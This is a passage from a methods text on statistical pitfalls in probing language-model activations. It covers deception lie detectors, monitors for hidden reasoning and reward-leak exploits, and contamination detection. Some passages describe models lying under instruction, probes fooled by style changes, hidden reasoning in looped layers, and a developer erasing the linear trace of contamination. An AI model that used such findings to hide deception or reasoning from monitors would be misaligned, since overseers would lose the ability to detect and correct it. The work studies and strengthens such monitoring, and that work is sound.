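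The detectability limit is also optimistic, because it assumes that the probe already uses the best direction. On artificial data with a known separation, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum share of marked texts. By the square-root rule, they would need four to six times as many texts to detect a signal at that minimum.

In the same experiments, 162 of the 216 points on the curves passed Hai and Li's calibrated test. Of these, 159 remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only 109 did after a Bonferroni correction. Nearly all of the 53 results that Bonferroni removed were probably real, since the researchers had inserted the marked sentences themselves.

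For deception, the formula needs another change, because perhaps only the deceptive replies carry a signal. Suppose 30% of them score far above everything else and the other 70% look just like honest replies. The best AUC is then 0.3 + 0.7/2, or 0.65, so a cut-off of 0.70 would reject this probe even with unlimited data. Yet it would be a more useful monitor than a probe with bell-shaped scores that just reaches 0.70. It could catch 30% of deceptive replies with almost no false alarms, while the other probe would catch 6% at a 1% false-alarm rate, as calculated earlier.

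### Sizing a dataset from a pilot study

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed an earlier way to choose how much data to use when comparing two probes, for instance on activations from two different models. The researcher first runs both probes on a small pilot dataset and records their accuracies, $R_1$ and $R_2$. If these are nearly equal, there may be no difference to find. Otherwise, she uses a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how far a trained classifier's accuracy can fall short of that of the best classifier of its kind. She chooses a dataset large enough to keep this shortfall to at most half the observed difference, so that it can't reverse the ranking of the two probes.

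For a finite set of possible probes $\mathcal F$ and a probability $\delta$ that the bound fails, the required number of training examples is

$$n = \frac{8 \ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{(R_1-R_2)^2}$$

Zhu and colleagues then checked by simulation whether such datasets gave a power of at least 0.8. They repeatedly drew samples of test examples and applied McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that exactly one of the two probes labels correctly. If the first probe alone is correct on $b$ examples and the second alone on $c$, the test statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, and the difference between the probes is significant at the 0.05 level when the statistic exceeds 3.84. The power is the share of samples with a significant difference.

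The comparisons below use BERT, GloVe, and a version of BERT that the researchers damaged by training it on scrambled text. GloVe is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. The ranges come from pilots of different sizes.

| Comparison | Difference in pilots (points) | Recommended training examples | Training examples that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT, detecting swapped words | 8.8–14.9 | 17,331–49,647 | 1,024 |
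| BERT and GloVe, detecting tense | 0.9–4.9 | 158,315–4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear probe and small neural network, detecting swapped words | 0.7–2.2 | 801,472–7,757,460 | more than 65,536, if any |

The recommended sample sizes are so large because the bound covers the worst case. It must hold for any data distribution and for whichever probe training selects, and Zhu and colleagues allow it to fail only once in 100 million times. With BERT's 768 dimensions, the logarithm in the formula is about 48, so a difference of 13 points requires about 22,000 examples.

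Even that number is too low for the bound as stated. A probe with 769 parameters (768 weights and a constant), each stored in 32 bits, can take $(2^{32})^{769}$ different forms, but the paper uses only $2^{32} \times 769$. The correct count raises the requirement from 22,000 to nearly 8 million. The recommended sizes still had enough power in the comparisons where the researchers found a difference, but this doesn't validate the bound, because much smaller datasets worked too.

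A power calculation gives smaller numbers because it treats the probes as fixed and counts only the noise in the test set. If two probes disagree on 30% of sentences and one is 13 points more accurate, McNemar's test needs about 140 test sentences for 80% power. This fits the result for damaged BERT, where 256 test sentences were enough. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, did similar calculations for medical tests with a baseline AUC of 0.80. Detecting an improvement of 0.10 took 36 to 142 people per group, and an improvement of 0.02 took 909 to 3,709, depending on the type of data and how strongly the two tests were correlated. These figures don't cover how many examples the probes need for training. A researcher can estimate that by training on increasing amounts of data until the held-out score stops rising.

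Pilot results are an unreliable basis for either method. For BERT and GloVe, the recommendation rose to 4.6 million because one pilot happened to show a difference of only 0.9 points. If the researcher in the invented experiment ran a pilot with 40 replies and got an AUC of 0.75, the 95% interval would run from 0.60 to 0.90. For 80% power after the Bonferroni correction, she would need about 670 replies if the true AUC were 0.60 and 38 if it were 0.90. The smallest AUC she cares about is a better starting point than the pilot's estimate.

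### What a failed cut-off shows

A probe can miss the cut-off even when the network has the property. The probe may have had too little training data, the test set may have been too small, or the researcher may have looked at the wrong layer or token. Zhu and colleagues treat their linear probe and small neural network as equally good on swapped words because they couldn't detect a difference in performance, but there could still be one.

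A confidence interval shows which values the experiment has ruled out. If the researcher's probe has an AUC of 0.66 on 40 replies, it fails her cut-off of 0.70, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.83, so the result is compatible with no signal and with quite a strong one. To claim that the probe has no useful signal, she should decide in advance the lowest AUC that would be useful and show that the whole interval lies below it.

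Ruling out a given AUC can take a lot of data. If the true AUC is 0.5, an interval from 40 examples has a 58% chance of excluding 0.70. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 66 examples, and an 80% chance of excluding 0.60 takes about 260. Intervals are also wider when the AUC is near 0.5 than when it is near 1. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives 158 subjects for an interval 0.1 wide around an AUC of 0.9, but an interval of that width around 0.5 takes about 510. Unequal classes increase the number needed. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with acute lung failure, planned for 193 patients, but only 41 were expected in the smaller group, and the interval around an AUC of 0.75 was still 0.66 to 0.84.

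A narrow interval around 0.5 rules out a useful score for that probe, but the network may still contain the property in a form that the procedure can't find. The researcher can test her procedure by planting a signal of known strength:

1. Shuffle the labels to remove any real link with the activations.
2. Add a fixed vector to the activations of every reply now labelled deceptive.
3. Run the complete analysis, including the folds, the penalty, the choice of layer and the correction for multiple tests.
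4. Repeat with new shuffles and count how often the probe passes.

The share of passes is the procedure's power to detect a signal of that size and direction. She can lengthen the vector until the share reaches 80%, which gives the weakest signal her procedure reliably finds. She should try several directions, because a ridge penalty suppresses directions in which the activations vary little. If the procedure nearly always recovers a planted signal but finds nothing with the true labels, she has good evidence that the activations contain no similar signal of that strength.

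Planting the signal in the text, as in Hai and Li's mixtures of marked and neutral sentences, also tests whether the signal reaches the activations that the probe reads. However, words such as "man" and "woman" are much easier to detect than deception, so a procedure that finds them may still miss a subtler property.

Using a more flexible probe does not reliably rule out non-linear signals either. In 72 tests with 300 sentences each, Hai and Li's linear probe detected the signal 69 times, a small neural network 53 times and a non-linear support vector machine 46 times. The flexible probes could represent more patterns, but they needed more data to learn them. Researchers who report a negative result should therefore state the type of probe, the layers tested and the smallest signal that the procedure could recover.

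## Signals that pass the test but do not show what was claimed

A probe can score well above chance on thousands of examples, even after correction for multiple tests, without detecting what the researcher was looking for. Suppose deceptive replies average 60 words and honest ones 45, both with a standard deviation of 15 words. A probe that uses only the length of a reply then has a true AUC of 0.76, enough to pass a cut-off of 0.70. Collecting more replies makes the probe more certain to pass, because the difference in length is real.

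Length is a confound here, a feature that differs between the two classes along with the property of interest. A permutation test cannot rule it out, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with length as well as with deception. The researcher needs a comparison in which length still differs between the classes but deception does not.

### Labels that the input gives away

The simplest such comparison is a probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to tell positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates. He used 144 prompts for training and 48 for testing, and no test adjective appeared in training. Held-out accuracy was 100% at the embeddings and stayed there through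 almost all of the 26 layers. Words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned one can classify the other from its embedding alone.

Leung's shuffled-label control did not reveal this. The gap between real and shuffled accuracy peaked at 0.73, which implies a shuffled accuracy of 0.27 at that layer. Chance is 0.5, so part of the gap must come from luck or from dependence between the prompts, but even a gap of 0.5 would have looked like a success.

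He then chose a label that no single word gives away. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. A linear probe that only adds up a score for each word can't solve this, because it would have to score "wonderful" above "terrible" to get the plain words right and below it to get the negated ones right. Accuracy was exactly 0.50 at the embeddings, 0.73 by layer 4, 0.97 by layer 6 and 1.00 by layer 8. The accuracies at the first three layers, between 0.56 and 0.64, are barely distinguishable from chance on 64 test prompts, but the later rise is clear. The best layer's accuracy is 1.00 in both experiments, so a cut-off on that figure would not distinguish them.

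Input baselines can also cast doubt on a proposed safety monitor. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima studied a tiny transformer that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, a design that might hide reasoning that would otherwise appear in text. Fatima trained it by reinforcement learning on a task whose input could leak the reward, then fitted probes to the activations after each pass. These probes all had an AUC of 1.0, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes on the input embeddings alone. A single bit recording whether the input contained a leak had an AUC of 0.99.

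Fatima concludes that the loop adds no information for monitoring this kind of exploit, but the experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because no probe can beat a baseline of 1.0. The conclusion still holds for practical purposes, since checking the input takes less compute. Fatima names three other classes of exploit where a depth-specific signal would be more likely.

A third way to find textual leakage is to edit the text. *The Illusion of Intent* describes probes that detect malicious requests to AI agents with an AUC of 1.0. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, the AUC fell below 0.10 across several language models. They take this as evidence that the probes rely on vocabulary instead of intent.

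The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second half needs more care, because an AUC below 0.10 is far below chance, so the activations for the edited prompts still differ in some way. Perhaps a malicious prompt without its alarming words looks more harmless than an ordinary one.

Matched pairs avoid this problem by holding the wording nearly constant from the start. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) compared harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar on the surface, using three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, the probes' AUCs were between 0.996 and 0.999. On the full set of 163 matched pairs, the same probes reached only 0.590 to 0.690. By the usual formula, the AUC of an uninformative probe would have a standard deviation of about 0.032 on a set of that size. Even 0.590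 is therefore unlikely to be luck, and the probes do detect something beyond surface form. But the first scores were so high mostly because the two kinds of request came from different sources.

Such a probe can still catch attacks. Schwarz's probe blocked 95.5% to 97.7% of the successful attacks in one test set, but it also blocked 59.6% to 68.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous.

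When the baseline is a text classifier, the researcher has to test the difference between its score and the probe's, which takes more data than testing either score against chance. Suppose the text classifier has an AUC of 0.70 on the 40 replies in one scenario and the probe has 0.80. If the errors of the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.078, so the probe's lead of 0.10 is only 1.3 standard deviations, too small to be significant. With 400 replies, the same lead would be about four standard deviations.

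### A hundred randomised networks

A text classifier doesn't rule out a contribution from the network's architecture, because even layers with random weights combine the words of a text. Leung didn't probe a network with random weights, so some of the rise in his second experiment could in principle come from the architecture combining words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test for this. The title refers to the 2009 brain scan of a dead fish. Correcting for multiple tests was enough to fix that result, but the paper is mostly about results that survive such a correction. To run the test, researchers replace the network's weights with random ones, keep the correct labels, run the whole probing procedure, and record the score. They repeat this for many randomised networks and calculate the p-value as for shuffled labels, by counting the randomised networks that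 score at least as high as the trained one. With 100 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099.

Their first experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews on IMDb. At each layer of BERT, they averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sentence and trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive or negative, with 10-fold cross-validation. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the 100 randomised copies of BERT. At the 0.05 level, this means for each layer, at least five randomised networks did as well as the trained one. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, but not enough to be significant.

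This is less strange than it sounds. In a randomised BERT, each word $v$ still has its own vector $e_v$, even if the vector means nothing. If a text has $T$ tokens and word $v$ occurs $c_v$ times, a probe on the average embedding computes, apart from its constant,

$$w \cdot \bar a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_v c_v\,(w \cdot e_v)$$

Training can set $w$ so that "superb" adds to the score and "awful" subtracts from it. The probe is then a word-counting classifier limited to 768 weights. The random layers that follow distort the word vectors without erasing them.

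The second experiment predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as in earlier studies, and only those layers scored significantly above the randomised networks. The effects were also much smaller when measured against those networks than against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

For the third, the researchers used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and trained probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations on its name. This time they randomised only the layers and kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which means they accounted for nearly half the variation in coordinates before the first layer. R² fell to about 0.38 by the end of the randomised network. Probes on the trained network's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations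 higher than probes on the randomised ones.

The researchers conclude that the trained layers add to the spatial information in the embeddings. Their randomised comparison doesn't establish this by itself, because the random layers made the coordinates harder to read, with an R² of 0.38 against 0.45 for the embeddings. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would easily beat the random layers and still be worse than no layers at all, so the claim also requires a score above 0.45. The 25 standard deviations don't measure how much the layers add, because they are relative to the spread among randomised networks, which can be tiny. The paper describes the improvement as slight.

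The test only measures how much more information the trained network offers than a random one, so a network can fail it and still contain the information. The researchers give this caution about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the outer layers of BERT may contain plenty of it and still fail the test.

The p-value covers the randomness of the weights but not the choice of sentences, because all the networks process the same sentences. A test at the 0.05 level will still pass up to one randomised network in 20 at any given layer, although the paper claims that no false findings of this kind can remain after full randomisation. It will pass more if a researcher reports the best of several layers without also taking the maximum over layers for each randomised network.

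### What each comparison tests

These comparisons differ in what they leave intact, so a probe can beat one and fail another.

| Comparison | What it leaves intact | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations of the trained network | The activations carry some information about the labels |
| Classifier on the text | The text, without the network | The probe finds more than this classifier can |
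| Probe on the trained embeddings | What training stored about single tokens | The layers make the label easier to read |
| Fully randomised network | The text and the architecture | Training makes the label easier to read |
| Trained embeddings with random layers | Token information and the architecture | Trained layers do better than random ones |
| The same model before further training | Everything learned earlier | The further training strengthened the signal |

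A control task measures the probe's capacity by testing whether the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, so it complements these comparisons but does not replace any of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a comparison that takes little compute. This does not work for an ordinary ridge probe, because the probe's predictions depend on the activations only through the dot products $a_i \cdot a_j$, which rotation does not change. Every rotated copy would therefore get the same score as the original, and the p-value would be 1 however strong the signal.

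In the invented experiment, testing 100 randomised networks would require 48,000 passes through an 8-billion-parameter model, one for each of the 480 replies in each network, and 192,000 probe fits with five folds. If that is too much computation, the researcher could use 20 networks, and the lowest possible p-value would then be 1/21, or 0.048. She should start with the embeddings and a text classifier, because they need almost no computation and are often enough to answer the question.

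### When the correction is an estimate

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows that subtracting an input-only baseline's accuracy from the probe's and testing the remainder can mislead. Braun wanted to detect benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data included the questions later used to test it. The method trains a probe to separate the suspect questions from similar ones that the model has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the model's activations may reflect earlier exposure to the suspect questions, or the two sets may differ as texts.

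According to Braun, an earlier probe by Liu and colleagues had an AUC of 0.698 on a collection where the seen texts were older than the unseen ones. Other researchers had found that a classifier with no access to the model could separate such collections, so this AUC may not show that the probe detected what the model had seen. On deliberately contaminated models, where the seen and unseen questions came from the same benchmarks, the probe's AUCs were 0.540 and 0.519. Those models had seen the questions only once or twice, so a weak signal may also explain part of the drop.

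Braun simulated activations, with no memorisation, for two sets of items that differed in surface features. At each layer, he subtracted an input-only classifier's balanced accuracy from the probe's, then tested the largest difference at the 0.05 level.

| Features in the input-only classifier | Its balanced accuracy | False-positive rate of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.609 | 0.53 |
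| 1,200 | 0.570 | 0.99 |

Each row had the same number of examples, and the two sets were equally different. But a baseline classifier with more features has to estimate more weights from the same amount of data, so its accuracy falls and the probe seems to beat it by more. A researcher who added thousands of features to make her baseline more thorough could make it easier to beat.

Braun's remedy is to test the shape of the accuracy curve across layers instead of its height. He gives each layer a weight $u_\ell$, with the weights summing to zero. If $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $C$ is the accuracy of the input-only classifier, then

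$$\sum_\ell u_\ell\,(A_\ell - C) = \sum_\ell u_\ell A_\ell$$

because $C$ is multiplied by zero. The size of the control set no longer matters, and the false-positive rate falls to between 0 and 0.025. The test now supports a different claim, that the two sets become easier to separate at some depths than at others.

Surface differences can also become easier or harder to detect in deeper layers. When Braun made them grow by 50% across the simulated layers, the new test had a false-positive rate of 72%. He therefore splits the unseen items into two groups that differ on the surface, measures their accuracy curve, and subtracts it. The model has memorised nothing in either group, so this curve estimates the effect of surface differences alone. In the same simulation, subtracting it brought the false-positive rate back to 5%.

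On real models, the subtracted curve was very noisy. Braun re-estimated it with different random splits for deliberately contaminated models. The curve's contribution to the test statistic had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution, which treated the curve as known. If the two errors are independent, the true standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+1.30^2}$ to $\sqrt{1+1.56^2}$ times the assumed one, or 1.64 to 1.85 times. Under a normal approximation, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate would then have a rate of 16% to 19%.

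The study's only nominally significant result had a p-value of 0.0075 before Braun included the uncertainty in the correction and 0.0745 afterwards. This adjustment assumes normal and independent errors. Braun acknowledges that neither is certain, since both calculations use some of the same items, but treating the correction as exact is clearly worse.

The method found no contamination in any model, including those Braun knew to be contaminated, so a negative result on another model would be poor evidence that that model is clean. One or two exposures during training may have left no linear trace, or one too weak for this test to detect.

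### Deception probes under a change of style

Some confounds become visible only when a researcher changes them. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar trained probes on four Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The training data were answers to 1,000 factual questions, each answered once under a system prompt to be honest and once under a prompt to give deliberately false answers. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUC of at least 0.998.

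Kumar then instructed the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate, poetic, robotic or sarcastic, and applied the same probes to 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each style. The average AUC fell to 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, in order from the smallest model to the largest. He suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the incidental cues that the probes had learned.

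To fix this failure, Kumar added four of the styles to the training set and tested the new probes on the four unseen styles. Their average AUC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest model. He concludes that the collapse came from narrow training data, not from any limit in the network's representations.

The new probes are much better, but varied training may explain only a small part of the improvement. In the second experiment, Kumar also retrained probes without the extra styles, and their AUCs on the unseen styles already averaged 0.916 and 0.921. For the largest model, he had used layer 34 instead of layer 27. The original probe had averaged 0.485 on the same four styles, so the AUC rose by 0.44 before he added any varied data and by a further 0.06 afterward.

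Both layers of the largest model gave nearly perfect scores on clean data, so no cut-off on those scores could have shown which layer would still score well when the style changed. When many layers score near the maximum, picking the highest-scoring one is almost arbitrary. A researcher can choose better by testing layers on a few changed styles and reserving other styles for the final test.

Even a probe that works in every style may not detect lies. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the right answer despite the deceptive prompt, so it may not have lied. The probe separated these examples from honest answers as well as it separated the real lies. The AUCs were 0.999 and 0.998 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.998 and 1.000 for the largest. A probe that detects false answers should have failed on the correct ones, so Kumar's probe apparently detects that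 the model is operating under a deceptive prompt. He notes that this could still reflect an intention to deceive, which would be useful to a monitor, but a simpler trace of the prompt would give the same result.

Tests on other kinds of deception gave similar results. Each probe scored at least 0.98 on the type of data it was trained on. But for the largest model, the probe trained on instructed falsehoods had an AUC of 0.147 on cases where the model's statement contradicted its estimated belief.

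von Klinski and colleagues, whose comparison of role-playing models under a shared system prompt exposed one failing lie detector, looked for the confounds behind such failures. For one test, they asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The right answer broke the formatting rule and a wrong answer obeyed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine earlier probes had AUCs between 0.032 and 0.393, so they tended to rate the obedient falsehood as more truthful. The ninth scored 0.956, but on ordinary role-play answers it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

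They trained a new probe on true and false statements, including examples where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. The probe scored 1.000 on this test and on two others for related confounds, but this was almost guaranteed because they had designed the training data to remove those confounds. The probe's AUC of 0.976 on role-play answers that share a system prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas.

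Checking for known confounds can't show that none remain. On Gemma 4, a probe based on the question "did you lie?" passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confound tests almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 on role-play answers under a shared prompt. They infer that other confounds remain unidentified.

### What interventions add

None of these comparisons tests whether the network uses what the probe reads, which takes an intervention. Besides steering with the probe's direction, a researcher can remove it from the activations:

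$$a' = a - \frac{w \cdot a}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Removing the probe's direction from the activations makes the probe give every reply the same score. If the researcher in the invented experiment removes the direction while the model writes its replies, and the share of deceptive replies falls, the model probably relied on something along that direction. She should compare the fall with the effect of removing other directions that carry as much variation in the activations, which is a fairer test of whether any disruption of that size would have had the same effect. A randomly chosen direction is a weak comparison because it usually accounts for little of the variation.

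A successful intervention doesn't show what a probe's direction represents. Suppose Kumar's probe detects the instruction to lie. Removing its direction might make the model ignore the instruction. Deceptive replies would then become rarer, as they would if the probe detected deception itself. To tell the two apart, the researcher still needs cases where the model lies without being told to, or is told to lie but doesn't.

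A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because a network may have several routes to the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting only one unit to zero never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who tested each unit separately would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the output.

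When the input is 0, setting $A$ to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that $A$ can affect the output. Replacing a unit's value with the one it would have had on another input can therefore reveal an influence that deletion misses. The researchers know which units to change in this example, but they regard finding the right interventions as an unsolved problem in a large network, where the alternative routes may be active only in some contexts.

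Removing one probe's direction may also leave the same information elsewhere in the activations. The researcher can check by training a new probe after the removal. If the new probe's AUC is still high, unchanged behaviour is little evidence about whether the network uses the property. If the AUC falls to chance and the behaviour stays the same, there is stronger evidence that the network does not use the property, though the information could remain in a non-linear form. Braun points out that a developer could exploit this by deleting the linear trace of contamination while keeping most of the boost that contamination gives the model's scores.

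Interventions need randomised comparisons as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which causal methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Some of those methods search through many possible explanations or fit a flexible mapping between the network and a proposed algorithm, so they can find a good match by chance, just as a researcher can by picking the best of many layers to probe. A researcher who uses such a method should repeat the whole search on the randomised networks, not just the final intervention.
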